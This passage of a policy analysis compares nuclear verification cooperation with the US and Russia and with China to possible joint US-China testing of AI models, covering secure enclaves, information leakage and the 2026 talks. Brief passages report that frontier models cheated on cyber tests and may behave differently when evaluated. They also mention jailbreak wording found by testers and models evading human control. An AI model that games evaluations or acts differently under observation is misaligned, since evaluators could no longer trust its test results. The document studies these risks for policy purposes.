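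The two governments then presented what they had learned to the other signatories in the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Joint Contribution on the Lessons Learned from the First United States/Russian Federation* (2001). The commission, based in Vienna, is preparing for the treaty. The United States has continued to help with inspections since then, and about 50 experts from more than 30 countries have visited the former Nevada test site to learn what an underground explosion leaves behind, according to the CTBTO.

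A decade after the joint explosions of 1988, the same two countries were still practicing verification together, for a different treaty. But their laboratories had been working together on many subjects since 1992, so it is hard to say how much of the later exercise resulted from the earlier experiment.

### How the work with Russia ended

The work with Russian laboratories ended in stages, and the first came before the war in Ukraine.

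| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Russia declines to renew the agreement that covered the Nunn-Lugar program |
| 2013 | The agreement lapses, and a narrower arrangement allows some work to continue |
| From February 2014 | Both governments refuse to authorize meetings between their nuclear weapons scientists |
| 2015 | Russia announces its withdrawal from the narrower arrangement |
| October 2016 | Russia suspends agreements on surplus plutonium and on nuclear research, and ends one on converting research reactors |
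| February 2026 | New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expires |

Russia said in 2012 that it no longer needed American money to do the work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Why We Still Need to Cooperate with Russia on Nuclear Security* (2016) points out that Moscow was expelling other American organizations at the time and may also have wanted to show anger about American missile defenses. Congress later suspended almost all funding for such projects in Russia.

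After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, Washington was willing to continue security work but not joint science or nuclear energy, and Moscow wanted the reverse. Hecker writes that each government treated the work the other wanted as a favor. The crisis sped up a decline in the laboratories' cooperation that, according to Hecker, had begun about a decade earlier because the two governments wanted different things from it.

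Legal agreements did little to prevent this. Hecker noted in 2016 that the two governments had signed several in the previous five years but had not used them. Those agreements permitted cooperation but did not require it. The threshold treaty requires a country that tests to admit the other's inspectors. New START had also required inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

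Much less is known about whether Russian sites kept the sensors working and the records up to date after the Americans left. In November 2016 Hecker credited Russia with enormous improvements in nuclear safety and security, but warned that the job is never done. A few months earlier, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had described Russia's security culture as relatively weak. Neither source cites a check of particular sites after the cooperation stopped.

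Russia has its own reasons to prevent theft, and it may have said it did not need American money because it had taken over the upkeep. But officials may equally have said so because they wanted the Americans out. The lack of reported thefts since then would not show that Russia kept up the work, because staff can neglect a site's alarms for years before a thief notices.

Contacts between the two countries' specialists continued in a reduced form. In November and December 2020, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the PIR Center in Moscow held four long conversations about arms control, according to CSIS's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control*. Unofficial talks like these can maintain ideas and acquaintances, but they don't give anyone access to storage buildings.

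Hecker believes the laboratories also built a "reservoir of trust and good will" that both countries can draw on later. That may be true of the people involved. But their governments would not even let them attend each other's conferences, and scientists who cannot meet will find it hard to pass that trust on to their successors.

### Fifteen years of talks with China

None of the Chinese programs created a duty to accept inspection, so there was no legal habit of inspection to lose. *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, by McKeon and Melamed, notes that the United States has a long record of arms control with Russia but has hardly negotiated with China on strategic issues. Dialogue did develop, much of it in a series of unofficial Track 1.5 meetings, which the Pentagon funded on the American side. Officials and military officers joined the experts but spoke only for themselves.

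*Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reviews the 22 meetings held between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. At first each side mostly explained its policies and worked out what the other's terms meant. From about 2009 the discussions became broader and drew more senior participants. The Beijing meeting grew from 29 people to more than 80, and the Chinese side came to include weapons scientists and officers from the nuclear missile force. Hu Side gave a detailed briefing on the modernization of China's arsenal, and the Americans gave one on how the United States and Russia verified arms reductions.

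Roberts, who took part in most of the meetings and briefly helped organize them, considers the process a success. The Americans learned the reasoning behind China's nuclear strategy, corrected some misunderstandings and helped train younger experts. But the two sides never agreed on what the main dangers were or what to do about them. The meetings also did not lead to official talks, which the Pacific Forum (2024), one of the organizers, describes as an essential goal. Some American experts thought China had gained more, because it learned to criticize American policy more effectively.

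When the Obama administration invited China to hold official talks on strategic stability, Chinese experts appeared unanimous in wanting to accept, according to Roberts, but the Communist Party refused. Roberts also criticizes his own side for not adapting its policy to what it had learned from the meetings. The participants evidently came to understand each other fairly well but could not get their governments to act on that understanding.

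The meetings ended when relations worsened. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing American sanctions on a Chinese military department and its head. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to Roberts's review, adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that several suffered harassment at American airports. The Pentagon then stopped funding the meetings, partly because it did not want unofficial talks to become a permanent substitute for official ones.

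A quieter dialogue on arms control, between Chinese scientists and a committee of the US National Academies, lasted longer. It began in 1988 and, as Yao reports, was still going in 2020. It survived both the spy scandal of 1999 and the decline in relations after 2017. This is the strongest case of a lasting working contact with China, but it involved no joint technical work or access to weapons facilities.

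### The accusation that China tested in secret

In 2026 American officials accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests despite the moratorium it declared in 1996. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a German analysis by Rombach and Wirth, treats the charge as unconfirmed. *Holding the line* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily for the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, presents the moratorium as proof of China's restraint and reliability.

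The suspicion is about "decoupled" tests, in which a country sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of the energy passes into the rock and the seismic signal shrinks. If the cavity cut the signal fiftyfold, a one-kiloton explosion would look like one of 20 tons. The National Research Council cites an estimate that the monitoring network could detect ordinary underground explosions of 10 to 100 tons, so it might or might not detect this one. Even if it did, confirming that an explosion smaller than a few kilotons was nuclear might need an on-site inspection, which China has no duty to allow.

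The 2002 assessment of the comprehensive test ban treaty also identified a second way to hide a test, among large mining blasts, and judged both methods difficult to carry out except at very low yields. The joint seismic work with China that fell through in 1999 might not have resolved the present dispute, but it would have given both countries better data to argue from.

Instead, the United States has experimented alone. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and mimicked a decoupled test. In 1988,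 the Americans and Soviets tried to settle a similar dispute over seismic readings at each other's test sites.

The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported in September that the Trump administration had been quietly holding talks with China about its growing arsenal. But scientists have less room to help. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports, citing his supporters and a US senator, that China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied such tests, on spying charges since November 2024. Whether or not the charges are true, his detention will probably make other seismologists more reluctant to visit.

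### Does trust last, or does cooperation follow politics?

Roberts reports that the American delegation to the Track 1.5 talks argued that practical cooperation between specialists creates confidence that gradually reaches their leaders. The Chinese delegation replied that confidence has to start with the leaders, and that working-level cooperation without it can do harm. They cited the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s as proof.

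The American view has some merit. Hecker writes that weapons scientists, especially the Russians, pushed their governments to let them work together after meeting through the 1988 experiment and the Geneva talks. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the Americans already knew whom to contact. He also argues in his 2026 essay that cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear power, although that claim would be harder to defend if the testing accusation proved true.

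Trust between specialists did not keep any of these programs going after their governments had turned against it. Work with the Russian laboratories stopped despite more than twenty years of friendships and joint publications. The Chinese experts could not bring about official talks. Those talks took place in 2026, several years after the unofficial meetings meant to prepare for them had ended.

Politics alone does not explain everything either. According to Willford, American and Soviet inspections under a separate treaty banning medium-range missiles continued without interruption while the Soviet state fell apart in 1991. They included a permanent watch outside a missile plant in each country. The treaty specified what inspectors could examine and provided for ten more years of checks after the last missile was gone. The American agency that did the work grew from 40 people in February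 1988 to 517 by the end of 1991.

A binding duty, with a staff to carry it out and something left to inspect, seems to protect verification from political shocks better than friendship does. Even then, verification depends on governments still wanting the treaty, as the end of New START shows. Trust seems mainly to affect how quickly and well people work once they have permission. The Chinese view fits the record better on whether cooperation happens at all.

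This judgment rests on a handful of cases, and most of the accounts come from participants. Restarts could provide better evidence. If trust lasts, laboratories that once worked together should begin joint work sooner than laboratories that never did, when their governments allow both to try. The American restart with China in 2004 is evidence against lasting trust, at least for the weapons laboratories. The civilian institute that had hosted the 1998 demonstration soon began another, but CAEP, where the Americans had spent years cultivating contacts, stayed out because of the wording of a letter.

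The records of officials who ended programs in 2012, 2014 and 2019 would also help, because they could show whether anyone weighed the scientists' relationships before deciding. The most useful evidence is probably in Russian maintenance logs. American and Russian specialists chose some of the security equipment together, but after 1997 American officials imposed standards for other projects without consulting the Russians. If the jointly chosen systems are in better repair today than equipment of a similar age from those other projects, at sites with similar budgets, then working together had a lasting effect despite the politics.

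## Which lessons carry over to AI models, and which do not?

Governments decided whether the nuclear programs went ahead. Once the work began, seals, escorts and closed canisters limited what each country revealed. AI evaluators could copy some of these procedures, but each one protected a particular kind of secret, and some secrets in an AI test can leak in ways that a bomb design could not.

### What an AI test can expose

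The table lists six things a rival could learn from testing a model and, for each, the nuclear safeguard that comes closest to protecting it.

| What a rival could learn | Nearest nuclear safeguard | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A closed canister, which visitors measured from outside | Mostly, if evaluators only send questions or the model runs on protected hardware |
| What an unreleased model can do | An information barrier that showed only agreed answers | Partly, because the agreed answer may itself be the secret |
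| Elicitation methods | Advance agreement on what scientists could discuss | Partly, because a high score shows that a better method exists |
| Dangerous test questions | Sealed equipment, with a duplicate for the host to take apart | Sealing could work, but inspecting a duplicate would reveal the questions |
| Security flaws | Escorts, and mock plants in place of real ones | Escorts would help little; a practice model would help more |
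| Answers that could train a copy | Limits on the data and samples visitors took home | Only if evaluators see or keep few answers |

Weights are probably the easiest of the six to protect, because evaluators can do much of their work by sending the model questions. A country that stole a bomb design would still have needed plutonium, a factory and perhaps a test explosion, whereas someone who steals weights needs only computers to run the model. Developers may therefore want to keep the weights even from some of their own staff, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). However, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists several tests that need direct access to the weights, such as examining the activity inside a model while it answers.

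Elicitation methods are harder to protect. At the training center near Beijing, Americans taught a general method for designing plant security and kept the details of real plants to themselves. With AI, the general method can itself be valuable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products. An evaluator who shares such a technique so that both countries can test properly also gives the other country a way to improve its models.

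One of the best ideas in the 1990 verification protocol does not carry over to test questions. The protocol let the host take apart a duplicate of the visitors' equipment, which worked because the equipment's design was not secret. Test questions have to stay secret, and a host who inspected a duplicate set would have read them. The host would still have reason to inspect them, since a question could be designed to make the model reveal confidential instructions or training data. Evaluators could let the host read a random sample from a large pool and then discard that sample, but if the questions were about making a pathogen, even the sample might be too dangerous to show.

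Flaws in AI models are a problem for joint testing because testers can exploit them from a distance. A tester who finds wording that defeats a model's safeguards can use it anywhere the model is on sale, whereas a visitor who noticed a weak fence at a nuclear plant would have had to return to the plant to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI already let British government testers look for such weaknesses, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. That arrangement relies on the testers reporting everything they find, but a rival's testers might keep the most useful flaws to themselves.

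A model's ordinary answers can also be valuable to a rival, which can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The 1990 protocol addressed a similar risk by barring visitors from taking home soil or loose rock that might hold traces of earlier explosions. An AI testing agreement could cap the number of questions and require evaluators to delete the answers. These limits would matter mainly for unreleased models, since a rival can already buy answers from models on the market.

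### How much a short report gives away

Suppose that American and Chinese evaluators agree on ten hazards, such as helping someone make a nerve agent or break into a bank's network, and grade a model on each from one to four. Each grade takes two bits to record, so a report of all ten gives a rival at most 20 bits of information, enough to identify one of about a million possible reports. The rival learns less if it could already guess most of the grades.

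A model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each contains eight trillion bits. Even if a dishonest evaluator smuggled out pieces of the weights through the grades, at 20 bits per report, it would take 400 billion reports to get them all. Releasing only a small agreed result therefore protects the weights almost perfectly, as long as nothing else leaves the test.

Now suppose the rival's evaluators read the questions and answers. With 100 questions for each hazard and answers of 2,000 characters, they would see two million characters of output. At one bit per character, roughly what the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated for English, that is 100,000 times as much information as the 20-bit published report contains. The evaluators would learn where the model goes wrong and which prompts get past its safeguards, and they could use the output to train their own model.

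So a short report limits exposure only if the process that produces it is also closed. On protected hardware, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the system has to encrypt the questions before they enter, protect the weights in the chip's memory, separate the computation from the rest of the machine, and keep the answers encrypted until they reach someone entitled to see them. Error messages and the time each answer takes could also reveal information.

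Counting bits has a limit, because it measures how much information a rival gets, not how much that information matters. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and the AI Security Institute was the only tester outside the United States with access to it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that within a week the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. A rival could learn a great deal from that warning, even though it fits in one sentence.

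No equipment can stop a test result from revealing something about the model. The nuclear information barrier worked partly because its green lights confirmed what the host had already declared, that a container held weapons-grade plutonium. With an unreleased AI model, the rival may learn something new from the result, so a government has to decide before the test whether it could accept the other country knowing the worst possible result. Repeated tests reveal more. Fifty reports in a year would carry up to 1,000 bits of information, and changes between reports would show which abilities the developer was improving.

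### Testing a model inside a locked computer

Until recently, testing a secret model on secret questions required one party to trust the other. Either the evaluators gave their questions to the developer, or the developer gave its weights to the evaluators. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) reported that Google DeepMind and its partners had avoided this choice by running the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read.

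Trask and colleagues explain how the method works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
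3. The chip calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the software in the enclave and signs it. Any change to the software would produce a different fingerprint.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use. If it matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

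The developer may still not want to show exactly how its model runs, and the evaluator may want to hide its methods. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code and have the other side accept it, because the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes basic arithmetic, for example, but nothing that can send data out.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model well behind Google's best. AVERI, an American nonprofit that audits AI systems, used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators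 could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the test.

This went well beyond the previous attempt, which Trask and colleagues recount. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute tested an enclave with GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes GPT-2 as a stand-in for Anthropic's own model. Nothing in the trial was secret, so it could show that the system worked but not that organizations would trust it with something valuable.

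The 2026 pilot shows that they will, at least when they already get along. It also left several gaps that a rival would notice. Google could not rewrite its software to use only open components in the time available, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running, so the evaluators relied partly on Google to confirm it.

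The pilot also protected information in only one direction, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and read them to grade them. This did no harm, since anyone can use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But if Chinese evaluators read an unreleased American model's answers, they would collect the two million bits of the earlier example rather than the 20. To prevent that, a program inside the enclave would have to grade the answers, and nobody could read them afterward to check its grading. The engineers who built the plutonium measuring machines had the same difficulty when faults appeared only in secure mode.

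Speed is a smaller problem than scale. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 percent and say that legal agreements and code review now cause most of the delay. But the pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while frontier models need many chips working together, and the team has not yet extended the method to a cluster. NIST, a US government agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that take the same general approach, protecting both a developer's model and other people's data. It plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

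### Who would trust the chip?

An enclave still requires trust. Its security guarantees hold as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker do not collude to break them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the commercial versions are essentially joint products of hardware and cloud companies, so the companies that must not collude are already business partners. The pilot depended on Intel, Nvidia and Google. A Chinese developer would have to trust these three American companies to refuse a request from the American government, and an American developer would have the same worry about Chinese equipment.

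Taking apart a duplicate would not fully verify the hardware. Modern chips have features too small for anyone to inspect completely, and specialists in warhead verification have the same difficulty with digital information barriers, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

In response, the researchers used an analog barrier. They sent neutrons through the test objects, with foils of enriched uranium in the beam to disguise the exact composition. The method rejected a fake made of depleted uranium and accepted the genuine item. Warhead inspectors can therefore protect the secret without relying on digital chips. This approach does not carry over to AI evaluation, because frontier models run on digital chips, which nobody can fully inspect.

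Researchers are looking for other solutions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data center and the outside world, so that neither country has to trust every chip inside. This resembles measuring around a canister instead of opening it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a device to AI chips. The device would act as a neutral inspector and report only whether the chips' use complied with an agreement. Its casing would have to withstand tampering by a determined state. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes such mechanisms as possible but estimates that they would take several years to develop and deploy.

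For now, enclaves are a promising information barrier between organizations that trust the same American suppliers. They have not solved the nuclear laboratories' problem of building a single machine whose results two governments would both trust, despite their suspicion of each other.

### Why capability is harder to measure than yield

Under the treaty that banned medium-range missiles, nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty prohibited, from the similar-looking SS-25, which it allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that trained experts could check nuclear measurements against objective standards, but that AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance.

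The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, as the long dispute over Soviet yields showed. Still, each explosion had a single true yield, and one explosion of known size could calibrate the measurements of all the others at the same site, because the rock stayed the same.

AI evaluators could borrow part of this idea by both testing the same open-weight model. If American evaluators score it at 60 percent and Chinese evaluators score it at 45 percent on the same questions, the difference must come from how they ran the test. They could then compare methods, as American and Soviet scientists compared their readings of the same explosion. But they could not safely add 15 points to every later Chinese score, because models differ from one another far more than neighboring patches of rock do, and a prompt that helps one model a great deal may do little for another.

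A deeper problem with using tests to check a limit on AI capability is that even an honest score establishes only the minimum a model can do, because better elicitation might bring out more. Under a treaty that capped nuclear yield, inspectors could estimate both an upper and a lower bound on the yield. A promise that a model cannot guide someone through making a pathogen is true only if the best possible evaluator would find no such ability, and evaluators have no reliable way to know when their testing has met that standard.

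Even a perfect test of an AI model would go out of date, because a developer can retrain the model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards the day after the evaluators leave. The yield of the 1988 explosion in Nevada, by contrast, will never change. A fingerprint of the weights would reveal changes to them, but only if the other country could check the computers where the model runs, which would be far more intrusive than a test. The fingerprint also would not reveal improvements made outside the weights, such as a better way to use the same model.

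Inspectors at a data center would have little physical evidence of whether its computation was permitted. At an enrichment plant, they can measure whether uranium is suitable for a power station or a bomb, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that permitted and prohibited computation leave no such physical traces to tell them apart.

Unlike a bomb, a model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2026, the British institute found that all five frontier models it checked had cheated on cyber tasks, which shows that evaluators cannot simply trust how a model behaves in a test.

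### Private owners and a short lead

Governments owned every bomb, laboratory and test site in the nuclear programs, so when leaders in Washington and Moscow agreed to a joint explosion, their weapons scientists carried it out. An American president who agreed to joint AI testing would still need companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to take part, and their testing arrangements with the US government are voluntary. Chinese officials, who already make testing compulsory, could probably get a company to take part more easily.

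Companies also keep secrets from each other. An American developer might accept that a Chinese evaluator cannot steal its weights but still object if the results helped an American competitor. The terms for outside access are unsettled even among Western organizations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops with developers, evaluators and officials in late 2025 to work out what those terms should be.

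The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to negotiate around. In the British institute's tests, leading Chinese open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The 1990 protocol required a host to announce a nuclear test at least 200 days ahead, or about six and a half months. If AI tests required the same notice, a Chinese model could catch up with a frontier model by the time evaluators arrived to test it.

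A secret about today's model loses much of its value within a year, so testing older models should do either country little harm. But the lead is so narrow that a small leak could change who is ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a 2022 model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Joint tests could have a similar effect if they made both governments feel safer than they were.

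### What other comparisons conclude

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often reject such comparisons because AI is a general-purpose technology, is mostly in private hands, is hard to detect, and develops unpredictably. Hatz replies that comparisons can still supply concepts for thinking about strategy, show which policies are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

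That defense is convincing for broad questions of strategy, but it is less useful to someone who wants to copy a procedure, because whether a procedure works depends on the details.

The work closest to the problem of joint testing is political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarizes it, complex safety technologies are harder to share than simple ones because explaining them takes close technical cooperation, which exposes sensitive information and so requires a high degree of trust. Early permissive action links, or weapon locks, were simple enough to describe in general terms, but later versions were more closely tied to the weapons they protected.

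Trust sometimes helped with complex technology. In a project on monitoring Russian warheads, American scientists who knew their Russian counterparts well could warn them that a design would not work, without describing the American one. An AI evaluator could similarly tell a counterpart that a score looked too low without explaining how to raise it. This would still reveal that a better method existed, but it would reveal much less than explaining the method would.

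RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also starts from permissive action links and reaches a more cautious conclusion. It accepts that the United States may benefit from making a rival's technology safer, and that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later. But because technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable, it suggests that discussing how each country manages risks and reports incidents may be safer.

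The nuclear exchanges also suggest starting with dangers from people whom neither government controls, which for AI means criminals and terrorists who might misuse it. The work against theft in Russia spread to many sites, while the machines for checking weapon plutonium never went into routine use. The parallel is limited, because a good test of whether a model can help make a bomb may contain some of the information needed to make one, which a better storeroom lock does not.

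Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks of cooperation. It could advance the most capable models worldwide, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They then consider these risks in four areas of research.

| Research area | What limits the risk | What increases it | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Researchers can stick to claims both sides already know about | Inspectors could learn about a data center's security; a rival could plant a backdoor in the checking tools | Less challenging |
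| Shared protocols and good practice | These mostly write down common knowledge | A state could steer standards to its own advantage | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure | General testing software reveals little | Shared computers and tools could help build more capable models | More challenging |
| Evaluation methods | Researchers can choose topics such as false or biased answers | Elicitation methods and cyber tests are sensitive; joint tests need access to models | More challenging |

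The ranking is based on judgment rather than measurement, and it applies more to research than to use. For example, inspecting data centers could reveal a lot, even though designing the inspection method may reveal little.

Joint testing falls in one of the two harder areas, but Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid it. They distinguish writing a benchmark together, which gives a rival little opportunity for harm, from joint tests that require privileged access to models and computers. After their paper came out, the 2026 pilot showed that evaluators can keep their questions from a model's owner. The same technique could also hide the evaluators' elicitation methods, but then the other country could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

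## What kinds of testing with China does the record support?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had begun official talks on AI, but joint testing was not on the public agenda. The closest item was an exchange of good practice in testing models before release. The nuclear record supports going somewhat further and having both countries run the same tests on models that anyone can already download. It offers much less support for letting either country's evaluators test the other's unreleased models.

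### The talks of 2026

In Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the AI talks, two years after the last official dialogue on AI safety. Their teams discussed AI in New York on September 20, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The two sides also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

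Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. On September 26 both governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the announcement, and the White House version uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

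Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the two countries discussed, notes the same gap. It identifies the main dispute as who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security. China wants reciprocal rules so that Washington cannot set the threshold alone. The commentary also links the channel to a near miss that CNN had reported on September 18. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to write a report that wrongly said a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. The timing suggests a link, but neither government has connected the channel to the incident.

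In October 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, previewed the November dialogue after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, named three likely subjects: a shared way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in governing AI. The article did not mention joint testing.

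On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could involve nothing more than each side describing its procedures.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

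If the dialogue held a separate session in November, neither government appears to have published what it covered. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they agreed on such requirements, they would for the first time have a commitment about AI models to verify.

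### Six options, from least to most exposing

| Option | What it reveals | What the other side can check | Nearest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | The method, including any use it has in building better models | Whether its counterparts understand the danger | Locks on nuclear weapons; courses at the center near Beijing |
| Parallel testing | Whatever each side chooses to report | Whether the reports are detailed and consistent | Russian certificates and videos from buildings Americans could not enter |
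| A common test set, run on open-weight models | The questions, and roughly how skilled each side's evaluators are | Whether both get the same score from the same model | The exchange of data on past explosions in June 1988 |
| A joint exercise on a model chosen for the purpose | How the evaluators work, and some of their tools | Whether the procedures work with both sides present | The two joint explosions of 1988 |
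| Testing unreleased models | What a country's newest models can do | A claim about one particular secret model | Machines for checking weapon plutonium, which never went into routine use |
| A joint laboratory | Nearly everything its staff know | The laboratory's own work, but not work elsewhere | None in the three programs; the rejected Baruch Plan of 1946 comes closest |

The order applies when the tests cover the same subject, but the subject can matter more than the format. Explaining how to test a model's skill at making pathogens could expose more than a week of joint testing for biased answers would.

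### Sharing methods: the case of weapon locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent a thief or rogue officer who has a weapon from setting it off without the code. The locks could give the Soviet Union more control over its weapons without making them more powerful.

Washington later refused China similar help. RAND attributes the refusal to a lack of earlier contact between specialists, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favor sharing. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s fit this explanation. They were small and began only in 1995, and the subjects Washington approved that year did not include weapons safety.

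But the technology had also changed, and Ding found that explaining the later locks would have revealed more about the weapons. China was asking about these more sensitive locks, and the United States had little experience of working with Chinese weapons scientists. Because both the technology and the relationship differed, the contrast between Moscow and Beijing does not show that closer ties between scientists would have been enough to get China the help it wanted.

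American officials also objected to sharing the locks with Pakistan because they feared it would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. RAND sees the same risk in AI, because armed forces are more likely to use a model they think they can control. They could then put a somewhat safer but still unreliable model into a military system, where it might start a crisis.

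Some AI safety methods also improve the model directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. Raters can reward a model for refusing to help a terrorist or for repeating Communist Party ideology. RAND gives a less obvious example, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model to help judge whether it is safe. In a few cases this research has led to more efficient model designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

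Sheehan proposes weighing how much a method improves safety against how much it improves capability. By that test, the United States should want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure those percentages in advance, and a method's effect on capability may become clear only after others have built on it.

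The closest AI equivalent to an early weapon lock is probably a containment measure for tests, such as the restricted internet access and live monitoring that Britain's AI Security Institute adopted in 2026. If Chinese evaluators adopted the same precautions, Americans would be safer from an accident in a Chinese test, and the evaluators would learn very little about building a more capable agent.

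RAND prefers less technical subjects, including incident reporting, where the Americans might be the ones who learn more. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some kind of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing whether to adopt it.

### Parallel testing and the Russian assurances

Sheehan, who favors parallel work, thinks shared approaches to testing for dangerous abilities could be among the most valuable results of the talks. His examples of such abilities are discovering new pathogens and deliberately evading human control. He thinks each country will make the most important decisions internally, for reasons of national security, whatever the other country does. The talks would help each country make those decisions well.

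American officials could not simply believe a Chinese statement that a developer had tested for some danger. But Sheehan argues that a conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. An evaluator could ask how the Chinese team noticed that a model was cheating on a test and what it changed afterward. Someone who has run such tests can usually describe what went wrong. That description is reasonable evidence of competence, but it does not show that a particular model is safe or that officials will act on the results.

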